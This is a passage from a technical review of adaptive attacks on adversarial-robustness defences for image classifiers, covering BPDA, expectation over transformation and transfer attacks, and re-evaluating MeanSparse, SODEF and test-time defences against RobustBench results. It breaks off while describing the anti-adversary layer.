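To attack thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump in the encoding with a ramp that starts at the same pixel value and rises steadily. The encoding's designers had combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy against perturbations of about 8/255, using an attack they had built for it. Adversarial examples from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered this to 67%, and BPDA using these ramps lowered it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%.

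BPDA must replace the component only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used the substitute on the forward pass, the attack failed completely on one defence and was many times less effective on another. BPDA usually needs more iterations than plain PGD because each step follows an approximate gradient. It also works on components that are differentiable but nearly flat, where the true gradient is of little use.

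An attacker still needs a substitute that resembles the component. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) therefore proposes preprocessing functions whose output is far from their input, so that the identity function approximates them badly. This defeats the version of BPDA that uses the identity as its substitute, but the attacker can still look for a better one. Tramèr and colleagues caution that BPDA isn't a general method for arbitrary non-differentiable functions and only suits those that are already almost differentiable.

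Post-processing usually makes it easier for the attacker to choose a substitute for the added component. The layers after the component were not trained with it, so its output must stay close to what they received before, or accuracy on unmodified images would collapse. The identity function is therefore a natural first substitute for an inserted layer.

### Averaging over random draws

If a component is random, the attacker estimates the gradient of its average behaviour. With $r_1, \dots, r_n$ as independent random draws,

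$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[f_r(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

This technique is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye and colleagues used it against a network that drops random units in every layer, whose designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Averaging ten draws at each step reduced accuracy to 0% at about 8/255. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had dismissed an attack on many random patterns as computationally impossible. Their attack on a small fixed set of patterns left 32.8% accuracy, while EOT reduced it to 0%.

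An attack on a defense that averages its outputs has to include the averaging in every step. Mixup Inference, for example, blends the input with other images at test time and averages the network's outputs over fifteen blends. Its designers applied it to an adversarially trained network with 42.5% accuracy under attack and reported about 57% under their own adaptive attack. That attack ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting changes to the image, but an average of failed attacks is likely to fail too. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the entire blending procedure at each of 50 steps. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, which reduced the gain over the base model from about 14.5 points to 1.4. They thought more steps or repetitions would probably reduce accuracy further, but the blending made further runs computationally demanding.

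Averaging can also help against a deterministic component with a very jagged output. To attack k-winners-take-all, an activation function of this type, Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 random changes to the image at each step.

### Attacks computed on the base model

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on one model and tests them on another, so the attack doesn't need the target's gradients. Transfer attacks are often weak because even two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly inside if their training started from different random weights. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks usually can't refute a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy.

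Post-processing gives the attacker a much better source model for transfer attacks than usual. The base model shares most or all of its weights with the processed model, or forms part of it, and an attack on the base model already exists. Checking whether the images that fooled the base model also fool the processed one takes a single forward pass per image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises choosing a source model as similar as possible to the target, which makes the base model an obvious candidate.

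A transfer attack can still fail because it stops too early, even when the processed model is vulnerable. Suppose the class in the one-unit example flipped above 0.3 instead of 0.55. An attack on the base model would move the input from 0.2 to 0.4, succeed and stop. The processed model still outputs 0 at 0.4, so the adversarial example fails, although 0.6 would have worked. BPDA runs the processed model at every step, so it would have continued to 0.6. Carlini and colleagues recommend using adversarial examples that the source model misclassifies with high confidence, since these are less likely to depend on the exact position of the boundary.

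High accuracy under a transfer attack is therefore only weak evidence that a processed model is robust, but low accuracy is as conclusive as it would be under any other attack. Adding BPDA and the transfer attack to AutoAttack's four attacks cannot weaken the evaluation, because an image again counts as lost if any of them succeeds.

### Components with an optimisation loop

When a defence runs an optimisation loop on each image, the attacker should first check whether the loop is actually hard to differentiate through. One defence against attacks that change only a few pixels repeatedly compressed each image using a transform related to the Fourier transform. Its designers had shown only that the compression undid adversarial examples computed without it. Tramèr and colleagues found that every step was differentiable and attacked the whole procedure directly. On handwritten digits, their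 attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

If the gradients do vanish, the attacker can apply BPDA to the entire loop, treating it as the identity. Athalye and colleagues did this with PixelDefend, the image-cleaning method described earlier, and reduced its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. They also combined PixelDefend with an adversarially trained classifier, as a post-processing paper would, and found the combination no more robust than the classifier alone.

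The attacker can also search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged. This requires a differentiable function $h$ with $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$, where $g$ is the loop. The attacker sets $x = h(z)$ and searches over $z$, and so no longer has to differentiate through the loop. Athalye and colleagues used this reparameterisation against Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit image with a similar one from a generative model. They found adversarial examples that the generative model could produce. A perfect loop would have left these unchanged, but the actual loop altered them. They then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images. Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven defences that they did not fully defeat.

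### A loss that targets the weakest part

An attack can follow its gradient perfectly and still fail because it maximises the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. One defence they studied trains a detector for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Its designers attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes. But if the right class's score rises from 5 to 9 while the highest wrong score rises from 3 to 7, that loss increases by 4 and the decision stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues instead maximised the lead of one wrong class over all other classes, including the right one, and repeated this for every wrong class, which reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.

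When a model has several parts, it often helps to find the part that determines the outcome. Another defence computed each class's score from four terms and also used random sampling. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the terms differed much between classes, and attacking that term alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than 5%. To also fool the defence's detector for suspicious inputs, they altered each image until its internal features matched those of an unmodified image from another class.

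### What thirteen defences showed about adaptive attacks

The examples from Tramèr and colleagues come from a study of thirteen defences published at three leading conferences. The share of defence papers that tested against an adaptive attack had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues found all thirteen defences substantially less robust than claimed. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

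The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without checking whether it suited the new one. One defence, an ensemble of networks, was no obstacle at all. Its reported accuracy was 48% at a limit of 0.01, measured with ten iterations of PGD. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and 250 iterations reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%, and a different type of gradient attack eventually reduced it to 0%.

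Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their results don't give a failure rate for defences in general. They didn't select the defences by outcome, though, and they report every one they chose.

Several of the defences, when combined with adversarial training, did worse than adversarial training alone. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, fell from 50% to 32% accuracy under attack once the attack averaged over 40 random masks per step, while the same architecture with ordinary adversarial training keeps over 40%. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in ME-Net's training was too weak to make the network much more robust. Post-processing avoids this problem because the base model has already finished training against an ordinary PGD attack. The large falls in these studies are therefore a poor guide to how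 much a post-processed model will lose, but a much smaller fall could erase a claimed gain of one or two points.

Croce and Hein had run AutoAttack on four of the thirteen defences, and on two of those four it succeeded only partly, while an adaptive attack succeeded completely.

### Why the designers' own attack doesn't settle the matter

A failed attack never proves robustness, whoever runs it, and designers also have to try hard to break something they have just spent months building. Carlini and colleagues warn that it is easy to fool oneself, because accuracy stays high whether the model is robust or the attack contains a mistake. An error that makes the model look good can easily go unnoticed because it doesn't prompt the search for a bug that a bad result would.

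Such errors can be small. In one of the thirteen papers, the code for PGD left out the sign function, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient. That attack succeeded on 8.5% of images with the usual loss and on more than 32% with another loss, a far larger gap than normal. The designers later said they had left out the sign function on purpose.

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete. If designers change the component after an adaptive attack succeeds and then rerun the same attack, it is no longer adapted to the version they publish, but is a fixed test that the component was tuned to pass. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

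Outside attackers face the same limit, but they have a reason to keep looking. Their results are still not exact. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence with one detector per class, doubling the iterations and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. They reasonably took this as a sign that their estimate was close. But if a post-processing method claims a gain of one point, an uncertainty of one point is as large as the claimed gain.

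### Can anyone compare adaptive attacks?

A serious objection to designing a separate attack for each model is that the results then depend on the designer's skill and patience, so a leaderboard would compare attackers as much as models. Croce and colleagues excluded models with zero gradients from RobustBench partly because tailored attacks are hard to standardise. Tramèr and colleagues go further and argue that no automated tool can replace attacks designed by hand.

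But results from different attacks can be compared. The accuracy measured under any attack is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, and the lowest bound is the most informative. If the attacker publishes the altered images, anyone can check them, even if the attack was improvised.

The objection has more force when only one model gets a tailored attack, since extra effort can only lower a score. The base model should therefore be attacked with the same effort. It has no added component for BPDA to replace, so BPDA becomes plain PGD, which the attacker can run with the same loss and the same numbers of steps and restarts. This should barely change the score of an ordinary adversarially trained network, because stronger attacks have broken few images that AutoAttack missed. Capping computation would not make the comparison fairer, since, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a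 model isn't more robust because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

A common test is still useful as a minimum. An earlier site, RobustML, relied only on evaluations that outsiders submitted, and Croce and colleagues observe that it received too few to give a full picture of the field. RobustBench avoids this by running AutoAttack itself, but its ranking is still uneven because determined attackers have tested only some of the models. Comparing a processed model with its own base avoids most of that problem, since one careful attacker can test both.

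## Why did the record gains of MeanSparse disappear?

RobustBench's CIFAR tables list three MeanSparse models and the base model of each. Under AutoAttack, all three had higher robust accuracy than their base models. An attack adapted to the operator that MeanSparse adds then lowered their robust accuracy below that of their base models.

### How the operator works

Each layer of a convolutional network produces channels. A channel is a grid of numbers measuring how strongly one learned pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, appears at each position in the image. An activation function transforms these numbers before the next layer receives them. *MeanSparse* (2024) inserts an operator before every activation function in a trained network.

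The preparation takes one pass over the training data, which gives the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of every channel. The weights stay as they were. For a value $u$ in a given channel, the operator computes

$$T(u) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |u - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the width of the band around the mean. If a channel has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5, then at $\alpha = 0.2$ the band runs from 0.9 to 1.1. The values 0.93 and 1.05 both become 1.0, while 1.12 passes through unchanged. The name MeanSparse comes from another way of doing the same calculation: subtract the mean, set the small remainders to zero, and add the mean back. A list with many zeros is "sparse".

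### The case for the operator

The rationale is that small variations around a channel's mean are uninformative. According to *MeanSparse*, removing them hardly affects the model's ordinary accuracy but does "strongly attenuate the adversarial perturbations". An attacker can only make small changes to the image, and many of these become small changes to the internal features, which the operator can erase before they reach the output.

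The claim about ordinary accuracy holds up. On unmodified images, the three MeanSparse models in RobustBench's CIFAR tables lose between 0.03 and 0.09 percentage points compared with their base models. A simple calculation shows why the loss is so small. Suppose the values in a channel follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of real networks. The operator then flattens a fair number of values but removes very little of the channel's total variation, because the values it flattens were already close to the mean:

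| $\alpha$ | Values inside the band | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 15.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 23.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 3.1% |

The claim about adversarial perturbations is more doubtful, because the operator's output jumps at each edge of the band. The operator erases small changes within the band but magnifies those that cross an edge. In the example above, raising the input from 1.10 to 1.11 raises the output from 1.0 to 1.11.

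On average, the two effects almost cancel. If an attacker raises each of 10,000 values from the same bell curve, measured in standard deviations, by 0.01, the outputs rise by 100 in total without the operator. With the operator at $\alpha = 0.2$, about 8,415 values lie outside the band, and their outputs rise by 0.01 each, or 84 in total. The outputs of most values inside the band don't change. But about 78 values cross one of the two edges, and their outputs jump by 0.2 each, which adds nearly 16. The total is 99.8, so the operator reduces the attacker's change by only 0.2%.

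This calculation treats one channel alone and moves every value in the same direction, so it can't predict a network's robust accuracy. But it does show that a flat band around the mean is not enough to weaken a perturbation much.

### What the attacker's gradient misses

Inside the band, the output is always $\mu$, so the slope is zero. Outside the band, the slope is one. At the edges, the output jumps, so the slope is undefined. The software that computes gradients uses the zeros and ones and leaves out the jumps.

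In the example with 10,000 values, the gradient therefore predicts a rise of 84, but the real rise is 99.8. The operator removes about 16% of the response as measured by the gradient, which a gradient attack relies on, but only 0.2% of the real response.

The network has an operator in front of every activation function, so the effect can accumulate. If each operator blocked its share of values independently, a path from the output back to the image through ten operators would be open with a probability of $0.8415^{10}$, or about 18%. Deep residual networks, including the WideResNets near the top of the leaderboard, also have connections that skip groups of layers, and gradients can bypass the operators in those layers by following these connections. The attacker therefore still gets an incomplete gradient.

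ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, also has a slope of zero over part of its range, yet gradient attacks work well on networks that use it. ReLU's output changes gradually as a value leaves the flat part, whereas MeanSparse's output jumps by $\alpha\sigma$ when a value leaves its band. The slopes on either side do not reflect this jump.

An incomplete gradient can also point the wrong way. Suppose an attacker may move one pixel value $x$ anywhere between −1 and 1, starting from 0. The pixel affects the loss through two features. One goes through an operator $T$ that outputs 0 whenever its input is within 0.5 of zero, and the other doesn't:

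$$L(x) = 4\,T(x) - 2x$$

The model misclassifies the image when the loss exceeds 1.5. Near the starting point $T$ is flat, so the computed gradient is −2 and PGD lowers $x$. BPDA, which runs the real model forward but gives the operator a slope of 1 on the way back, computes $4 - 2 = 2$ and raises $x$. With steps of 0.2, the two attacks proceed like this:

| Steps taken | $x$ under PGD | Loss | $x$ under BPDA | Loss |
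|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

PGD makes progress for two steps, leaves the band on the wrong side, and then alternates between −0.4 and −0.6 for as long as it runs. BPDA makes the loss worse for two steps and succeeds on the fourth. Without the operator, the loss would be $2x$ and plain PGD would also succeed at 0.8, so the operator gives no protection.

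Larger steps or a different starting point would make PGD succeed here, because there is only one pixel value to search over. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and they affect thousands of features, some inside their bands and some outside. Features inside their bands contribute nothing to the gradient PGD computes. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a missing contribution matters most when the other contributions nearly cancel and it would have determined the sign.

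Three of AutoAttack's four attacks (both versions of APGD, and FAB) rely on these gradients, and the DLR loss can't restore them when they are blocked inside the network.

### The claimed records

*MeanSparse* reports higher AutoAttack accuracy for models on three datasets. In percent, the main claims are:

| Dataset and norm | Base model | With MeanSparse | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest change, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | +1.57 |
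| CIFAR-10, largest change, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | +1.01 |
| CIFAR-100, largest change | 42.67 | 44.78 | +2.11 |
| ImageNet, largest change | 59.56 | 62.12 | +2.56 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 84.97 | 87.28 | +2.31 |

The first version of the paper claimed a far smaller gain on ImageNet.

These would be large improvements for so little work. The 73.71% in the first row belongs to the large network from Bartoldson and colleagues that leads the CIFAR-10 table. Their smaller network, trained with the same amount of synthetic data, has 71.59%, so using the larger network added 2.12 points. MeanSparse seemed to provide a further gain three quarters as large without updating any weights.

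The gains also appeared in all five settings. This is good evidence against a lucky result on one test set, but it can't rule out a fault in the test that affects every result. If the operator weakens AutoAttack in the same way each time, the measured accuracy will rise each time.

### Under an attack adapted to the operator

RobustBench lists a lower best known robust accuracy for each of the three CIFAR models and attributes it to both versions of APGD with BPDA. The identity function is an obvious substitute for the MeanSparse operator in BPDA, because the operator never moves a value by more than $\alpha\sigma$ and already equals the identity outside the band.

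The results, in percent, are in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table and its CIFAR-100 table:

| Model | Base, best known | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, with BPDA | Claimed difference | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 | +1.57 | −0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 | +1.01 | −2.13 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 | +2.11 | −0.41 |

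For CIFAR-100, the claimed difference uses the base model's AutoAttack accuracy of 42.67%, as in the paper, while the remaining difference uses the slightly lower best known figure.

Adding BPDA lowered the three models' accuracy by 2.18, 3.14 and 2.53 points, so AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples for at least 218, 314 and 253 of the 10,000 test images. These drops are lower limits on AutoAttack's shortfall for the processed models, and each is larger than the gain claimed for that model.

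Having another chance at each image probably does not explain why the extra attack lowered the scores this much. On the ordinary adversarially trained networks in the two tables, extra attacks broke at most 13 images that AutoAttack had missed, and the smallest of the three MeanSparse reductions is more than sixteen times that. The successful attack was the main part of AutoAttack with a usable gradient for the operator, which is strong evidence that the operator's own gradient was the obstacle.

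MeanSparse also lost first place in both tables because of the adapted attack. The second CIFAR-10 model, based on RaWideResNet-70-16, ranks seventh, below its base model in fourth.

An October 2025 revision of *MeanSparse* describes the result as a new record in AutoAttack robust accuracy. This is still correct, because 75.28% and 44.78% remain the highest AutoAttack figures in the two tables. But AutoAttack is one fixed set of attacks, and the models' lower results under BPDA show that the result isn't a record in robustness.

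### Why the designers' own checks missed it

Besides AutoAttack, *MeanSparse* includes results for Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and for an adaptive attack. Both of these additional tests used a ResNet-18, which is much smaller than the record-setting networks.

Under Square Attack, the base network kept 57.37% accuracy and the MeanSparse version with $\alpha = 0.20$ kept 60.30%. This gain of 2.93 points is the best evidence in favour of MeanSparse. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking alone doesn't explain the gain.

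However, Square Attack was too weak to settle the question. The designers' adaptive attack, which does use gradients, reduced the base network's accuracy to 51.56%, 5.81 points lower than Square Attack did. Square Attack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 5.81% of the images on the base network, which has no operator to hinder the attack. Since it missed that many there, the share it missed could easily be three points higher on the processed network, which would account for the whole gain.

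The operator may also make the random search itself less efficient. Square Attack keeps a random change only if it improves the loss. If many features stay at their means until a change is large enough, some useful changes will bring no immediate improvement, and the attack will discard them. No experiment has separated this effect from a real gain in robustness. Running Square Attack on both networks with ever more queries would be enough to do so, because a gain due to slow search should shrink as the number of queries grows.

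Square Attack also runs as the last step of AutoAttack, where it didn't trigger RobustBench's 0.2-point warning flag for any of the three MeanSparse models. It must therefore have broken at most 20 more images on each, even though BPDA showed that more than 200 could still be broken. Only two of the 99 entries in the CIFAR-10 table have the flag. The rule works when random search can easily find the adversarial examples a model hides. Apparently, a random search with 5,000 queries couldn't find the ones MeanSparse hid, but a gradient attack that worked around the operator could.

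The adaptive attack came closer to addressing the problem by adding a penalty term to the loss. Under this attack, accuracy was 51.56% for the base network and 53.56% for the processed one, a gain of two points. But as *MeanSparse* describes the attack, it didn't replace the operator's zero slope. The gradient of the new loss still had to pass back through the network, where the operator multiplied the classification part by zero for every value inside its band.

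In the example with one pixel, a penalty could in principle help by rewarding the attacker for pushing $x$ out of the band. But $x$ can leave the band on either side, and only one side leads to a wrong answer. To choose that side, the attacker needs to know how the first feature affects the loss. The zero slope removes this information, and BPDA restores it.

*MeanSparse* also includes a test with 50 steps of PGD, but more steps don't solve the problem either, since each step uses the same slopes. In the example, PGD would still be moving between −0.4 and −0.6 after 50 steps.

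The designers tested MeanSparse with a gradient-free attack, an attack with a modified loss and an attack with many steps, each of which can expose some kinds of gradient masking. None of these attacks replaced the operator's gradient, which is the standard technique for a component that is flat in places and otherwise close to the identity. This technique, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), had been public since 2018. It takes only a few lines of code, and because the operator is the same throughout the network, one replacement works for every copy.

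### Does MeanSparse make models less robust?

All three MeanSparse models now have a lower best known robust accuracy than their base models. This doesn't prove that the operator reduces robustness, because both numbers in each comparison are only upper bounds on the true robust accuracy.

MeanSparse could still have improved robustness, but only if the base models' listed robust accuracies are too high. The first MeanSparse model's true robust accuracy is at most 73.10%, so the operator helped only if the base model's true accuracy is even lower, which would make its listed 73.71% more than 0.61 points too high. The listed figure would have to be more than 2.13 points too high for the second CIFAR-10 base model and more than 0.41 points too high for the CIFAR-100 one. Additional attacks on ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR networks have lowered AutoAttack's figures by at most 0.13 points,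 so a real gain is unlikely for all three models, and very unlikely for the second CIFAR-10 model.

By the same reasoning, the operator may have reduced robustness. If the base models' figures are nearly exact, the processed models really are less robust. The jumps at the edges of the band could explain this, since an attacker who moves a feature slightly past an edge changes the output by much more. But the calculation with 10,000 values suggests that the operator's average effect on a perturbation is close to zero, and two of the three remaining differences are small, at 61 and 41 images. For those two models, the safest conclusion is that the operator made little difference to robustness. The RaWideResNet's difference of 213 images is harder to dismiss, and nothing in the leaderboard explains why it is so much larger than the other two.

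Models with the operator classify unmodified images almost as well as before, so the network can clearly do without small variations of features around their means. The re-evaluation doesn't show otherwise, but it was a mistake to infer that an attacker needs those variations. The operator was added to networks that were already trained, so the results don't show what would happen if someone trained a network with it from the start, using BPDA to generate the adversarial examples.

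### The ImageNet and Euclidean claims

The three BPDA results cover only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under the ℓ∞ norm, so they don't directly test the claimed gains of 2.56 points on ImageNet and 2.31 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm.

The operator has the same flat band in those models, so they probably have the same weakness. If BPDA lowered their accuracy by 2.18 to 3.14 points, as it did for the other three, the ImageNet difference would fall to between +0.38 and −0.58 points and the Euclidean one to between +0.13 and −0.83. This is a rough guide, because the ImageNet limit is 4/255 instead of 8/255, and the Euclidean norm lets the attacker concentrate the change on fewer pixels. Either could make the masking stronger or weaker.

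The AutoAttack figures for these two models are poor evidence of a gain until a BPDA result is available. RobustBench has separate tables for ImageNet and the Euclidean norm, and readers can check there for a best known accuracy below the AutoAttack accuracy and a note that mentions BPDA. If the two accuracies are the same and there is no such note, the claim has the same support that the CIFAR claims had before the adapted attack.

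## What happened to other added layers and to defences that compute at test time?

Like MeanSparse, SODEF lost its gain under a better attack. SODEF, which is listed in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, adds a block based on a differential equation to an adversarially trained network. Its AutoAttack accuracy is 71.28%, which is 4.72 points above its base model's best known accuracy of 66.56%. A further attack lowered SODEF's accuracy to 64.20%, which is 2.36 points below the base model's.

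### SODEF and its stable features

Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, treat an image's internal features as a point that moves for a fixed time $T$ before the network classifies it:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z(t)), \qquad z(0) = h(x)$$

Here $h$ is the base network without its last layer, and $f$ is a small network that sets the direction and speed of the movement. A new last layer turns the end point $z(T)$ into class scores.

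The design relies on stable equilibria. An equilibrium is a point where $f$ is zero, so features that start there stay there. It is stable if features that start nearby move towards it. If the distance shrinks at a rate of 1 per unit of time, then after $T = 5$ only $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, of a small shift remains. To encourage stable equilibria, training penalises non-zero values of $f$ at the features of the training images and pushes the slopes of $f$ towards a form that guarantees stability.

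Kang and colleagues tested the block on a network from TRADES, a widely used adversarial training method. They froze everything except the last layer and trained only the new block, with these results in percent at 8/255:

| Attack | Base model | With SODEF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48 | 85.18 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08 | 70.90 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 53.70 | 64.15 |
| FAB | 54.18 | 82.92 |
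| Square Attack | 59.12 | 62.21 |
| AutoAttack | 53.69 | 57.76 |

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the weakest of the four attacks on the base model and the strongest on SODEF. Adding the SODEF block weakened the three gradient attacks by 10 to 29 points, but Square Attack by only 3. RobustBench failed to flag MeanSparse, but it did flag this problem in SODEF, one of the two flagged models in the CIFAR-10 table.

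### Why an attack on the base model was enough

Stability only protects against small shifts. If an attacker moves the features into the region that flows towards another class's equilibrium, the block makes the wrong answer just as stable as the right one. A one-dimensional example is

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = z - z^3$$

which has stable equilibria at 1 and −1. Suppose the classifier is right when the end point is positive. After $T = 5$, features that start at 0.5 end at 0.9999, and features that start at −0.1 end at −0.998. The sign never changes, so the block alters no decision and adds no robustness.

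It does change the slope. At 0.5, the end point moves by only 0.00036 for each unit the starting point moves. FAB assumes that the decision boundary is flat and uses this slope to estimate the distance to it. Here it would estimate about 2,750, although the true distance is 0.5. A real block has hundreds of dimensions, but the same effect would explain why FAB hardly lowered SODEF's accuracy.

An attacker can avoid the block's gradient because SODEF and its base model compute the same features $h(x)$. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) ran APGD on the TRADES base model alone and tested SODEF on the resulting images. SODEF's accuracy on 1,000 images fell to 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the base model under AutoAttack.

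Kang and colleagues had also tried a transfer attack from the same base model, but they transferred the images that AutoAttack returned. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if its attacks fail or if the model already misclassified it, so on this base model it altered only about 32% of the images. Repeating this test left SODEF with 60.9% accuracy. Croce and colleagues ran APGD so that it returned the image with the highest loss, even if that image hadn't fooled the base model. Such images can still fool a processed model whose decision boundary is in a slightly different place.

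In the same test, the larger model in RobustBench's table still classified 65.02% of the images correctly. Counting only images it classified correctly under both the transfer attack and AutoAttack gave the listed 64.20%.

The original paper had shown signs of gradient masking. On a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, PGD run directly on SODEF left 55.59% accuracy, while PGD examples made on a network without the block left 34%. Kang and colleagues mention masking as a possible reason. In another experiment, with a simpler block, the direct attack was stronger, which they took as evidence against masking.

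The tests of different integration times are harder to reconcile with real robustness. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in front of the block and a Euclidean perturbation limit of 0.5, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 4.52% at $T = 6$ to 80.16% at $T = 8$. Such a small increase in integration time is unlikely to have made a fragile network that robust, but it could easily have made the gradients unusable.

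### k-winners-take-all

The other model that RobustBench flags is the network whose AutoAttack accuracy of 18.50% fell to 7.40% when Square Attack ran 30 times. It uses the k-winners-take-all activation function from *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019), which keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets all others to zero. The function was part of the network during training, so it is not post-processing, but it is an earlier example of a component with a discontinuous output.

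Suppose a layer produces 3.00 and 2.99 and keeps only the larger value. If the next layer subtracts the second value from the first, its result is 3.00. If the first value falls by 0.02, the second is kept instead, and the result jumps to −2.99. Such jumps can be as large as the values themselves, whereas MeanSparse's are limited to the width of its narrow band.

Xiao and colleagues intended this effect. They wanted the gradient to be undefined at so many points that an attacker couldn't follow it. They also argued that BPDA would fail, because they knew of no smooth substitute and any substitute's errors would build up from layer to layer.

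Tramèr and colleagues attacked a different k-winners-take-all network, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a claimed robust accuracy of 50.0%. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. When they plotted the loss near an image, it stayed roughly level, jumped, and became level again.

The gradient on each flat stretch gives no information about the next jump. But the average gradient over many nearby images shows the overall trend, so the attacker doesn't need to replace the activation function. Averaging over 20,000 altered copies at each of 100 steps took two million gradient computations per image and lowered accuracy to 0.16%.

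That is far below what adversarial training achieves without k-winners-take-all. RobustBench lists several adversarially trained ResNet-18s above 50%. As with ME-Net, the attack used in training was probably too weak, because PGD fails on the jagged loss surface.

### Nine defences that compute at test time

SODEF is also one of nine defences in the study by Croce and colleagues. Each defence runs an iterative computation for every image it classifies, either to clean the image or to adjust the model. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except for closed-loop control, which they tested at 2/255. The time column shows classification time relative to the base model alone, and accuracies are in percent.

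| Defence | Successful attack | Time | Claimed | Re-measured | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarially trained base* | | | | | |
| SODEF | APGD transferred from the base | 2× | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Hedge Defense | Transferred APGD with BPDA and averaging | 46× | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Anti-adversary layer | RayS, which uses only predicted labels | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| AID-Purifier | APGD with BPDA | 40× | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
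| Contrastive purification | APGD with BPDA and averaging | 407× | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| *Other base* | | | | | |
| Closed-loop control | APGD with BPDA | 59× | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Self-supervised purification | APGD with BPDA over intermediate images | 518× | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| ATLD+ | APGD | 4× | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Score-based purification | APGD with averaging | 176× | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

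The five adversarially trained base models were produced by several training methods. SODEF used TRADES, AID-Purifier used the method of Mądry's group, and the anti-adversary layer used a network trained to withstand changes to its weights as well as to its inputs. The Hedge Defense and contrastive purification results are for networks trained with extra data.

None of these five base models gained robust accuracy from the defence; one stayed level and four lost between 1.0 and 5.5 points. The smaller losses are weak evidence of harm, because most of the tests used 1,000 images, so one point is ten images. The loss is clearer for AID-Purifier, which alters each image until a detector no longer classifies it as manipulated. Under direct attack, it also lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 23.3% to 18.2%.

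The defences with weak base models raised accuracy, but to levels well below ordinary adversarial training. Score-based purification reached the highest accuracy, 33.7%. Its original evaluation used the identity as a substitute for the gradient of the cleaning process, although every step is differentiable. Croce and colleagues computed the real gradient and averaged it over 200 random draws, which halved the claimed accuracy in only ten attack steps.

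AutoAttack's return of unaltered images also affected other evaluations. For contrastive purification, transferring AutoAttack's output from the base model left 67.0% accuracy, while transferring the worst images that APGD found left 63.9%. The defence's designers had noticed that AutoAttack seemed weaker than plain PGD, which should have prompted them to check the images it returned.

Some of the re-measurements are approximate. Croce and colleagues wrote their own version of Hedge Defense because its designers had released no code. They ran contrastive purification on batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened it, and searched for undocumented settings of closed-loop control. The table's 34.5% for that defence comes from their reproduction of the designers' attack, for which the designers had reported 50%.

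### The anti-adversary layer

An adversarial attack lowers the model's confidence in the right class. The anti-adversary layer tries to cancel this by moving the image in the opposite direction. It doesn't know the right class, so it uses the model's own prediction:

1. Classify the image $x$ and record the predicted class $\hat{y}$.
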